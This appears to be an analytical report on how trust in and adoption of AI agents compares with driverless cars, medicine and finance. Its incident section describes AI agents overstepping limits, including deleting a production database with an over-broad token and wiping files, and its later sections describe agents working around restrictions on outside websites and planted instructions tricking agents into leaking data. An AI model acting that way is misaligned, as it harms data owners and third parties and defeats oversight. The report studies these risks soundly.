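### Driverless cars, before and after a ride

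Surveys suggest that many people distrust driverless cars. The motoring association AAA found in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

In a 2024 survey by the research company J.D. Power, 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of those who had not. The gap overstates how much a ride changes people's opinions, because people who already trust driverless cars are more likely to book a robotaxi.

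A poll of a whole city avoids some of this problem because it includes people who have never taken a robotaxi but see them every day. The San Francisco political group GrowSF found that 67% of the city's voters supported robotaxis in 2025, up from 44% in 2023. But GrowSF favours the technology, and allowing robotaxis on the street takes less trust than riding in one.

This distrust has probably not held Waymo back much so far. A new service needs only a willing minority, and 13% of US drivers is roughly 30 million people, while Waymo gives about half a million rides a week. For now, Waymo's permits, fleet and service areas limit it more than public opinion does. Distrust can still matter indirectly, because regulators answer to the majority who don't ride.

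### What users let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on trust in AI agents. It examines what people allowed agents to do, rather than what they said they thought of them. The data came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. To protect users' privacy, Claude sorted the records into categories, and people did not read them.

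At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over the same stretch of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often. Those with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

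Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On the scale used here, the agent moves from "acts after approval" to "acts under supervision".

The longest turns also got longer. The median lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic calls the gap between what its models could do alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of interventions per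 session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The agent also paused on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

In the wider sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

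There are several reasons to read these figures carefully:

- Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. At least 27% of the actions had nobody involved.
- The 0.8% is a share of single actions. If an agent takes 100 actions, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one is 55%. Real risks cluster in certain jobs, so most agents face less than this and some face far more.
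- The sample counts actions, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times weighs more than one that sends a single payment. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.
- The curves for experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day, weekends included. They are unusually heavy users, and people who disliked the agent had time to leave.
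- The data come from one company, which sells the product and argues in the same study against rules that would require approval of every action.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may also have come from people getting round to changing a setting. An automated check is now the default on several plans, so a repeat of the study could not measure trust in quite the same way.

### Earned trust or lapsed attention

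This evidence may mean that people come to trust acting systems through experience, so a lack of trust delays these systems without stopping them. Automatic approval rose gradually, and experienced users kept intervening. If so, the delay depends on how quickly people see a system's results. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a developer can see hundreds of results within a month. A diabetic who has an automated eye exam once a year learns almost nothing about how reliable it is.

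The other reading is that people stop checking before they have good evidence that the system is safe. Anthropic's paid testers grew less careful after fifty prompts, but fifty harmless prompts do not show that the next one is safe. Liking AI can make the problem worse. In *Examining Human Reliance on Artificial Intelligence in Decision Making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. When the guidance appeared to come from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. This pattern did not appear when the guidance seemed to come from humans.

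Anthropic's data can't be used to decide between the two, because they count interruptions and not the mistakes that users missed. Not all interruptions are signs of vigilance either. In 32% of them, users supplied corrections or missing technical context, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in only about 3% of turns. That could be plenty or far too little, depending on how often the agent was wrong.

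Both readings are probably right, for different kinds of error. People learn a lot from experience about common mistakes but very little about rare ones. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one session out of 1,000. After 50 sessions, 95% of users will never have seen this, and after 750 sessions 47% still won't have. They may have good reason to trust the agent on everyday bugs but no basis for trusting it not to delete a database. Most developers seem to recognize this difference, since they let agents write code freely but require approval for changes to systems.

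Judging by the 2015 experiments, developers should also have given up on coding agents, because they often see them make mistakes. They still use them, probably because they can correct the code, whereas people in the experiments had to accept the model's predictions unchanged. Users may be much less forgiving of an agent that sends the wrong payment.

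## Reversibility and time to react: what a person can still correct before and after an action

A company whose agent pays the wrong person may never get the money back. People can more easily let a machine act when they can repair its mistakes. They may also have to let it act when a task leaves no time for a person to respond. These two considerations fit most of the record in driving, medicine, finance and software, with some clear exceptions.

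### Stopping, undoing and making up for a mistake

How reversible an action is depends on how much of its effect someone can undo, what that costs, and how long they have to do it. A phone's owner can usually restore a deleted photo exactly, for free, within about 30 days. A shopper can return a coat but may have to pay the postage. A surgeon can't put back tissue that a jet of water has washed away.

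The deadline for undoing an action is easy to overlook. According to Railway's *Backups*, the hosting company keeps daily backups of customers' data for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If a program corrupts a customer's records and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup contains the damage. The newest clean copy is probably a weekly one, and restoring it loses 10 to 17 days of work.

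People can correct a machine's mistake by stopping the action before it takes effect, for example by cancelling a scheduled payment. After it takes effect, they can undo it, for example by restoring a file from a backup, or compensate for it, as a shop does when it refunds a customer it charged twice. The refund returns the extra charge but not any overdraft fee it caused.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how far they can be rolled back, an approach it traces to the saga pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem devised for databases in 1987. A saga breaks a long job into steps and pairs each with one that cancels it. If a travel site has booked a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by logging their steps and compensating for them in reverse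 order when a task fails. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found some way of rolling back in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects, such as payments, in even fewer.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an action can be completely undone only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Of the 536 agent tools the paper classifies, 333 changed nothing, 31 had effects that an agent could reverse exactly, 115 had irreversible effects, such as sending a message to an outsider, and 57 fell in between. By contrast, under 1% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, probably because agents spend most of their time reading and editing.

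The sorting is uncertain. When Sufi rechecked 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 stayed in the same class and 67 moved to a less reversible one.

Undoing a mistake can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a simulated colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes. Another method removed only the agent's edit, but when both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

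### What a check is worth

People can catch a mistake in advice before it has any effect. If they miss it, they may still be able to undo it or compensate for it. When a system acts, people lose that first chance unless its designers require approval or delay the effect, as an email program does when it holds each message for 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it.

Checking costs time, though. As before, $p$ is the error rate and $c$ the share of errors that a person catches. If each error that gets through costs $L$ after any repair and each check costs $k$, checking pays only when

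$$p\,c\,L > k.$$

In the earlier example of a medical AI, a doctor's check was worth $120, enough to pay for several minutes of the doctor's time. If a bank's software makes a wrong decision on one card payment in 500, and each mistake costs $10 to correct, a person who caught half of the mistakes would save an average of one cent per payment. But ten seconds of that person's time, at $20 an hour, costs more than five cents.

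Reversibility affects $L$, the cost of a mistake. If the bank could not correct its mistakes and each one cost $100, the same check would save ten cents on average and be worth making.

Waghmare and Sufi took 1,209 harmless runs from two tests of AI agents, on tasks such as customer service and office work, and counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent to ask a person. Under their own rule, the agent had to ask before any action it could not exactly undo. It would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a question.

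A looser rule that required approval only for the most serious actions would have produced 1,087 questions. In 29 other runs, planted instructions tricked the agent into a harmful action. The stricter rule would have required a person's approval for all 29 of these actions, and the looser rule for only nine. The agent ran on a model from early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to trick. The comparison also assumes that people refuse a harmful action when asked to approve it, although most of Anthropic's testers approved one.

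### The value of waiting

Economists have a theory of when to put off an irreversible decision. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry showed that waiting can be the better choice even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They considered whether to build on unspoiled land. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, when they may know more about what it is worth, but building now removes that choice. Option value is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

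The same reasoning applies to handing a task to a machine. Suppose a company is considering software that would act by itself. The software has a 60% chance of working well and gaining the company 100, and a 40% chance of working badly and losing it 120. The company could instead start with a trial in which the software only advises. The trial delays the benefits, so good software brings only 80, but the company can drop bad software at no loss.

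| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Let it act now, with no way to undo a bad result | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Run a trial first | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 | 48 |
| Let it act now, and undo a bad result at a cost of 10 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 | 56 |

If the company can't undo a bad result, the trial is worth 36 more than acting now. If it can undo one for 10, acting now is the best choice, even though the software is no more likely to work. Acting now becomes the best choice when the cost of undoing a bad result, including any harm done before somebody notices, falls below 30.

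The trial doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses a share $m$ of the bad cases and the company loses 120 on each one it misses, the trial's value falls to $48 - 48m$. That is still better than acting now without an undo as long as $m$ is below three quarters, meaning the trial catches more than a quarter of the bad cases.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. But some information about machines comes only from letting them act. Trying out software that advises surgeons where to cut can show whether they agree with it, but not how well a robot copes when the tissue moves. In such cases, the best trial is a real action that someone can undo, such as letting an agent change a separate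 copy of the code.

People seem to reason roughly this way. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong experimental support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more later make less irreversible choices now. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, justified keeping more of the forest but mattered less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. A company deciding whether to let software act may likewise gain more from a good estimate of the software's error rate than from a detailed calculation of the value of waiting.

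### When a person is too slow

The reaction window is the time between a system's output and the moment when it is too late to act. If a person can't respond within it, even perfect advice is useless.

For a car heading towards a stationary one, the distance needed to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time before the brakes come on and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h (31 mph), hard braking takes about 12 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning covers another 21 metres first, so the warning has to sound 33 metres away, about 2.4 seconds before impact. The automatic brake can wait until the last 0.9 seconds. Carmakers could make the warning sound earlier, but it would then go off more often when the driver already had the situation in hand.

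Crash figures support this. The IIHS study described earlier found a clear advantage for automatic braking over a warning alone. A PARTS study, reported by Autoblog (2022), found a larger one, with 49% fewer rear-end crashes for automatic braking and 16% fewer for a warning alone. An alert driver can still use the extra second and a half, so NHTSA's (2024) braking rule also requires a warning.

High-frequency trading leaves even less time. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, and trading opportunities can disappear within milliseconds. Exchanges cancel few mistaken trades, but a firm can usually sell what it bought in error, so most single mistakes cost little. Card payments leave a second or two, and the bank can correct most errors afterwards.

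Implanted defibrillators are different because their action is hard to undo. A needless shock is painful, but patients generally recover. A patient whose heart has gone into a deadly rhythm faints within seconds, and each minute without a shock cuts the chance of survival by roughly a tenth. Because the irreversible harm comes from waiting, the cautious choice is to let the device act. The OECD similarly argues that putting off a costly decision on climate change until the science improves may allow irreversible warming.

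The defibrillators on the walls of railway stations also analyse the heart's rhythm, but most models need a bystander to press a button before they deliver the shock. The bystander is already beside the patient, and pressing the button takes only a second or two and gives them a chance to make sure that nobody is touching the patient. So defibrillators require approval where a person is present and has something useful to check, and act alone where the patient may be asleep.

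### How the four fields compare

The order of the fields depends on whether they are ranked by how easily people can undo a mistake or by how little time people have to step in. The table shows one typical action from each field.

| Field and typical action | Ease of undoing (1 = easiest) | Shortness of time (1 = shortest) | How far action trailed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: approving a card payment or placing a trade | 2 | 1 | No measurable lag in trading, some in card fraud |
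| Driving: emergency braking | 3 | 2 | Under a year |
| Software: changing code in a separate copy | 1 | 4 | About 28 months |
| Surgery: cutting tissue | 4 | 3 | Still behind after more than 25 years |

Software should have been the first field where AI acted if only reversibility mattered, and the last if only time to react mattered. Considering both puts finance first, surgery last, and driving and software in between, which matches the order in which AI began acting in these fields.

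That is modest support for the explanation, because it has only four cases to fit and anyone who ranks them already knows the results. Surgery would probably have come last anyway, because cutting moving tissue is the hardest of the four tasks to automate. The software lag came entirely from the wait for a working product.

The comparison also depends on which action we treat as typical. If driverless taxis represented driving, driving would be much closer to surgery, because a serious crash is irreversible and a person watching may have only a second to prevent it. Human supervision can't make such a system safe, so the system has to be good enough by itself before anyone can use it widely. Automatic emergency braking was easier to introduce because its usual mistake is a needless stop, which can cause a rear-end collision but rarely hurts anyone badly.

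### Waterjets and blind spots

Thousands of patients have waterjet surgery on the prostate every month even though the machine permanently destroys tissue, which seems to contradict this account. Part of the explanation is that the surgeon has plenty of time to catch a mistake, both while planning and during the few minutes of cutting.

A surgeon who removes the tissue by hand can't put it back either, so irreversibility counts against the waterjet only if it is more likely than the surgeon to cut in the wrong place. Irreversibility counts more heavily against AI that learns from examples than against the waterjet, which follows a fixed program, because surgeons have less evidence about how often such AI goes wrong.

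Blind spot intervention is harder to explain. It trailed its warning by more than seven model years, though it should have spread about as fast as emergency braking, because it brakes or steers for a moment, its mistakes are usually mild, and the driver has little time to react. One possible reason for the lag is that the warning comes early enough to be useful. The light in the mirror usually comes on as soon as another car enters the blind spot, often before the driver has started to change lanes, while a collision warning sounds when a crash is seconds away. But the explanations given earlier, such as the extra sensors that intervention needs, are at least as plausible.

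### Harm that builds up

Advice can also lead to harm that nobody can undo. Radiologists who used the early mammography software ordered more biopsies, and a biopsy can't be reversed. The chance to catch an error before acting helps little if the person accepts every recommendation.

Reversible steps can together have an irreversible effect. Reading a private file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page, but an agent that has read the file can send its contents to a stranger by including them in the address of a page it opens. This explains much of the difference between the rules that Waghmare and Sufi compared. A simple rule requiring approval before each change would have caught 18 of the 29 harmful actions. The 11 it missed all involved fetching something from the web after planted instructions had reached the agent.

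The same thing happens more slowly in organisations. A company can switch off software in a minute, but the staff who used to do the work may have left.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

A backup makes a mistake reversible only if the mistake doesn't destroy the backup too. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The next day, its founder described what happened (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

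1. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it found that its login details did not match.
2. It searched the company's files and found an access token, a kind of password for programs. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway.
3. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the login problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.
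4. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it. The newest copy that Crane could find was three months old.

Railway could have given PocketOS time to stop the deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. But the agent sent its command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, where deletions took effect at once.

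Crane restored the old copy and spent the Saturday rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of them booking. Railway recovered the data three days after the deletion, and Crane confirmed this publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway says that it keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS got everything back, but only after its customers had spent a weekend without their records.

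The agent was only part of the problem. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had asked for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The agent, however, had access it didn't need and used it on its own initiative.

Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database in July after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*. At that speed, someone watching the screen could have saved some of the files at best.

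Nobody has counted how often agents destroy data, and press reports are a poor guide because dramatic cases get more coverage. Some reports are also wrong. In October, reports blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish reality show, but the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

In February, Claude Code deleted the database of the engineer Alexey Grigorev's online courses while he was watching. The deletion took two and a half years of students' work and all the backups he could see. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata) that he let the command run because the agent's reason for it looked logical. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

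Grigorev and Railway responded differently. Grigorev revoked the agent's permission to run commands on his infrastructure, so it now only proposes changes, which he reads and carries out himself. He also set up separate backups and a daily test that they work. Railway still lets agents delete data, but now holds every deletion for 48 hours, whether requested through the website or the API.

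## What the record predicts for AI agents

Other companies face the choice that Grigorev and Railway made differently, between taking authority back from agents and making their mistakes cheaper. The history of earlier systems suggests an argument about how quickly they will hand authority over:

1. Systems that act have spread later than systems that advise.
2. Liability, distrust and the difficulty of undoing mistakes caused the delay.
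3. AI agents face the same obstacles.
4. Agents will therefore spread slowly wherever the stakes are high.

Every step has exceptions or a rival explanation, so the argument needs narrowing before it can support a forecast.

### Advice did not always come first

Automatic braking followed collision warnings by less than a year. Trading algorithms had no advisory stage large enough to measure, and at Financial Engines, managed accounts outgrew the advice the company started with. These exceptions suggest that advice spreading first is a pattern in medicine and driverless cars, not a general rule.

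Most of these exceptions, though, occurred because a person had no time to act on advice, as with braking and trading, or because the customer could easily back out, as with a managed account.

The comparison also favours advice because it usually leaves out advisory products that barely spread, including most of those for doctors.

### Was acting simply harder to build?

A robot that removes a gallbladder is much harder to build than software that marks a scan. If difficulty explains the lags, they should end when engineers solve the problem, and courts and customers should matter little. Two of the best-measured cases support this explanation. Half of developers were using agents within a year of the first widely available one. The collision warning and the automatic brake, which share most of their technology, spread at almost the same time.

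But some machines hardly spread even though they worked and regulators had approved them. Hospitals didn't want the Sedasys sedation machine, and the eye-screening software reached well under 1% of American diabetics in five years. These cases show that a working product is not enough, but they are weaker evidence that liability, trust and irreversibility held the machines back, because lost income, the price of a camera and low fees explain much of the slow adoption.

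Difficulty and caution are also hard to separate, because how good a machine has to be depends on what happens when it fails. A small model makes this clearer. Suppose people accept an advisory system once its expected harm per task falls below some limit, and a person catches a share $c$ of its errors. Suppose they demand that a system acting alone do $f$ times less harm than that, because they can't undo its mistakes or don't know who would pay for them. The acting system then needs an error rate lower by a factor of $f/(1-c)$. If engineers halve the error rate every $h$ months, the extra wait is

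$$\text{delay} = h \log_2 \frac{f}{1-c}.$$

If people catch 60% of an advising system's errors ($c = 0.6$) and demand that an acting system be four times safer than the advising system with human checking ($f = 4$), the acting system can make only a tenth as many errors as the advising system makes before checking. Reaching that level takes about 20 months if errors halve every six months, and ten years if they halve every three years. Liability, distrust and irreversibility raise $f$, good human checking raises $c$, and engineering determines the halving time, $h$.

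This implies that people could be as strict with agents as they have been with surgical robots and still see much shorter delays, as long as the agents keep improving quickly. Inattentive users shorten the delay further by making advice less safe. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did, advice is hardly safer than action, and the delay falls from 20 months to 13.

The model assumes someone can measure the error rate. This is easy for common bugs but takes a long time for rare disasters, so an agent's developers may meet the required standard long before they can prove it.

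### No hardware, one model, no customers

AI agents differ from earlier machines in ways that should speed up their adoption. A clinic that wanted automated eye exams had to buy a camera, while an agent needs only a computer and a login. Anthropic could move many Claude Code users from approving each step to supervising by changing a default setting. A carmaker could not have done the same with cars that had a warning light but no automatic braking.

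The same model also serves many fields, so an agent that gets better at following long instructions gets better at handling contracts as well as code. But companies need more than the model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn what works separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy rules limit how much they can share.

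Workers' estimates support this. In a survey of about 9,700 of its users, Anthropic found that people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. They often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the context as things AI lacks. Copies of the same model also share its faults, which is why California barred Waymo's entire fleet from freeways and why insurers fear a single bad update.

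The strongest reason to expect agents to spread quickly is that firms can use them internally without needing customers' trust or regulators' approval. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours the company's agents worked interactively outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. As the agents spread, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Output also rose when the researchers followed the same employees over time. Anthropic makes the agents and employs people who are unusually keen to use them, so its experience is closer to an upper limit than to that of a typical firm.

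Even there, people became the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading everything their agents produce would take non-technical employees half their working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, but these tools save attention by leaving more of the work unread.

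### Internal agents on other people's websites

Agents in internal use have also affected outside systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders a false tip, which the site marked as spam.

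The people running those websites had not chosen to use an agent and could not supervise it, so outsiders bore some of the harm from its mistakes. Courts and regulators have usually stepped in when outsiders were harmed this way. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

The clearest changes so far are inside the laboratories. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation, and every training run that uses trial and error, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. These measures apply to the companies' own testing, so customers' agents can still open web pages and fill in forms.

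California could restrict Cruise's and Waymo's robotaxis within weeks because driverless cars need permits, which the state can suspend. An agent that submits a web form needs no permit, so no official can stop it that way. Australia's government has begun planning stricter rules, but rules take years. In the short run, agents are probably less likely than robotaxis to be halted suddenly after an accident, and their makers decide how much to restrict them.

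### Tool AI and agent AI

Even if liability and distrust slow the adoption of AI agents, competition may speed it up more. AI risk researchers debated this more than ten years before coding agents existed.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that powerful AI could stay a tool. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals of its own. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent and a tool both work out which action would score highest, but the agent then carries it out, while the tool explains it to a person. Since programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, Karnofsky thought they could leave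 out the second step and get most of the benefit with much less danger.

Karnofsky accepted that a tool that needed more data could gain autonomy gradually, with people ceasing to review particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Claude Code's users have done something similar, though perhaps as much out of habit as because the tool had proved reliable.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The economic reason comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the slowest part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $s$ of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can make it at most

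$$\frac{1}{s}$$

times faster. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, better software can never do more than double its speed. As the software improves, removing the person becomes more and more valuable, even if the result is worse in other ways. Branwen adds that people want outcomes rather than advice, and a driver would rather arrive than receive directions.

The other reason is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An AI that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more than one that waits for inputs. An agent can also always decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. That reasoning covers only performance, and an agent that can decline to delete a database is still more dangerous than a program that can't delete one.

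Branwen expected that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together would slow the move to agents, or even stop it in places, but that the pressure to use them would persist.

Coding supports part of each position. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the steps, since developers use the same model both to answer questions in a chat window and to run commands on a computer. Branwen was right about demand for agents. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and Copilot, which at first only gave advice, now has an agent mode.

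Competition moved the human check from each step to the pull request, where one review covers hours of an agent's work. We would expect this from Amdahl's law, because a team can get most of the time savings by cutting interruptions while keeping one decision at the end. Whether teams keep that last check depends on how much code the agents write, and at Anthropic people are already the slow step.

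Outside software, advisory systems have sometimes lasted. For three decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have sold mortgage software that only recommends a decision, despite the obvious savings from automating it. Amdahl's law also helps explain this. If a mortgage takes 40 days and the lender's decision takes one of them, automating the decision makes the process less than 3% faster. The pressure Branwen described is strong where approval is the main delay and weak where something else, such as a property inspection, takes longer.

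### Decades, or next year

The dispute is now about how fast AI will spread through the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

They argue in part that safety limits how fast AI can spread where mistakes are serious. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite a tool from the medical software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

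The sepsis tool is an awkward example, however, because hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before outside researchers showed how poorly it worked. Like the early mammography software, it spread quickly on weak evidence because it only gave advice. Card fraud is a better counterexample to the general claim, as neural networks have been making consequential decisions there since the 1990s.

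The other part of their case holds up better. Factories got little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. The gains came when they rearranged their factories around production lines and trained workers differently. If offices have to be rebuilt in the same way for agents, better models alone won't speed up the change much.

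*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion while accepting much of their argument. It grants that they may be closer to right about the labour market of 2035 and that institutions adopt technology slowly, but argues that this slowness reveals nothing about what institutions will eventually adopt. It also argues that search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, are better comparisons for AI. The choice of comparison matters a lot, but the record of AI that acts doesn't consistently support either side. Coding agents spread like smartphones, while driverless cars have taken more than two decades.

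In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on it than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

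Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical speed, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the increase. They estimate from this that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed-up by November. Simple extrapolations of several trends predict a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

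These forecasts have moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their dates only slightly, but three months later they brought them sharply forward. That last change came mostly from one estimate about one company, so another estimate could move the dates again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, cites other forecasters who also shortened their timelines that month, along with many sceptics.

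These positions answer different questions:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI is Not Normal Technology* | AI Futures Project | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon beat top experts at nearly everything? | Doubtful, and "superintelligence" is a confused idea | Eventually, and the change will be unlike any before | Roughly even odds before 2028 | Capability |
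| Will hospitals, lenders and other cautious institutions adopt it slowly? | Yes, over decades | Perhaps | Its milestones don't depend on this | Adoption |
| Does slow adoption make AI a normal technology? | Yes | No | No | Mostly capability |

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also separates AI's capability from its use. Users of its model of the American economy in 2030 enter one estimate of how capable AI will be and another of how extensively people will use it.

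The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about a superhuman researcher in 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption in hospitals. The project's forecasts depend on fast adoption only within AI companies, where customers and regulators don't slow it and the companies can test most of the work on computers. Adoption there is already the fastest on record.

In the delay formula, AI that speeds up engineering shortens $h$, the time the error rate takes to halve, so systems that act arrive sooner everywhere. But it can't speed up the collection of every kind of evidence. Showing that a surgical robot is as safe as a surgeon would still take hundreds of operations, however capable the AI that designed it was.

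### Agents outside software

Programming is still by far the largest use of agents, as the sample of agent actions described earlier showed. The best regular evidence on other work is the Anthropic Economic Index. It classifies conversations with Claude as "automated" when the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmented" when the user works through the task with the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that people using its chat product collaborated with the AI slightly more than they had three months earlier, while automation fell sharply among requests that developers' programs sent directly to the models. A few business tasks grew the most. Sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting e-mails to them, at least doubled its share of the developers' requests.

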